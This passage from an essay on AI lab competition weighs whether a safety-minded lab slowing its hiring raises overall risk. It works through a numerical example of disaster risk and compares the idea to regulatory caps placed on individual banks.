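A careful lab that slows its hiring for the sake of safety may lose ground to a less careful one, which could make the world less safe. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to build better AI. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow its frontier work unless the rest of the industry does too.

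Whether a careful lab reduces the risk of a disaster by growing fast depends on how much less careful the growth makes it. Suppose the lab has a 60% chance of leading the industry if it grows fast and a 40% chance if it grows slowly. The risk of a disaster is 4% if it leads and 10% if its rival leads. Growing fast is then safer, with an overall risk of 6.4% instead of 7.6%. But if fast growth makes the lab careless and raises its own risk from 4% to 6%, the overall risk is 7.6% either way, and any further loss of care makes slow growth safer. Nobody knows the real numbers, and every lab has reason to believe it is the careful one.

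A lab that hires more slowly may also fall behind less than the objection implies. Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster than its staff, so headcount is a poor measure of how fast a lab is advancing. Veterans who spend less time training newcomers can do more of their own work. A lab could also keep hiring salespeople quickly while hiring more slowly for the teams whose mistakes are most dangerous and hardest to notice.

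A limit that applied to every lab would avoid much of the problem. The caps on N26 and Wells Fargo each applied to only one bank, so competitors could take the business that bank couldn't accept.
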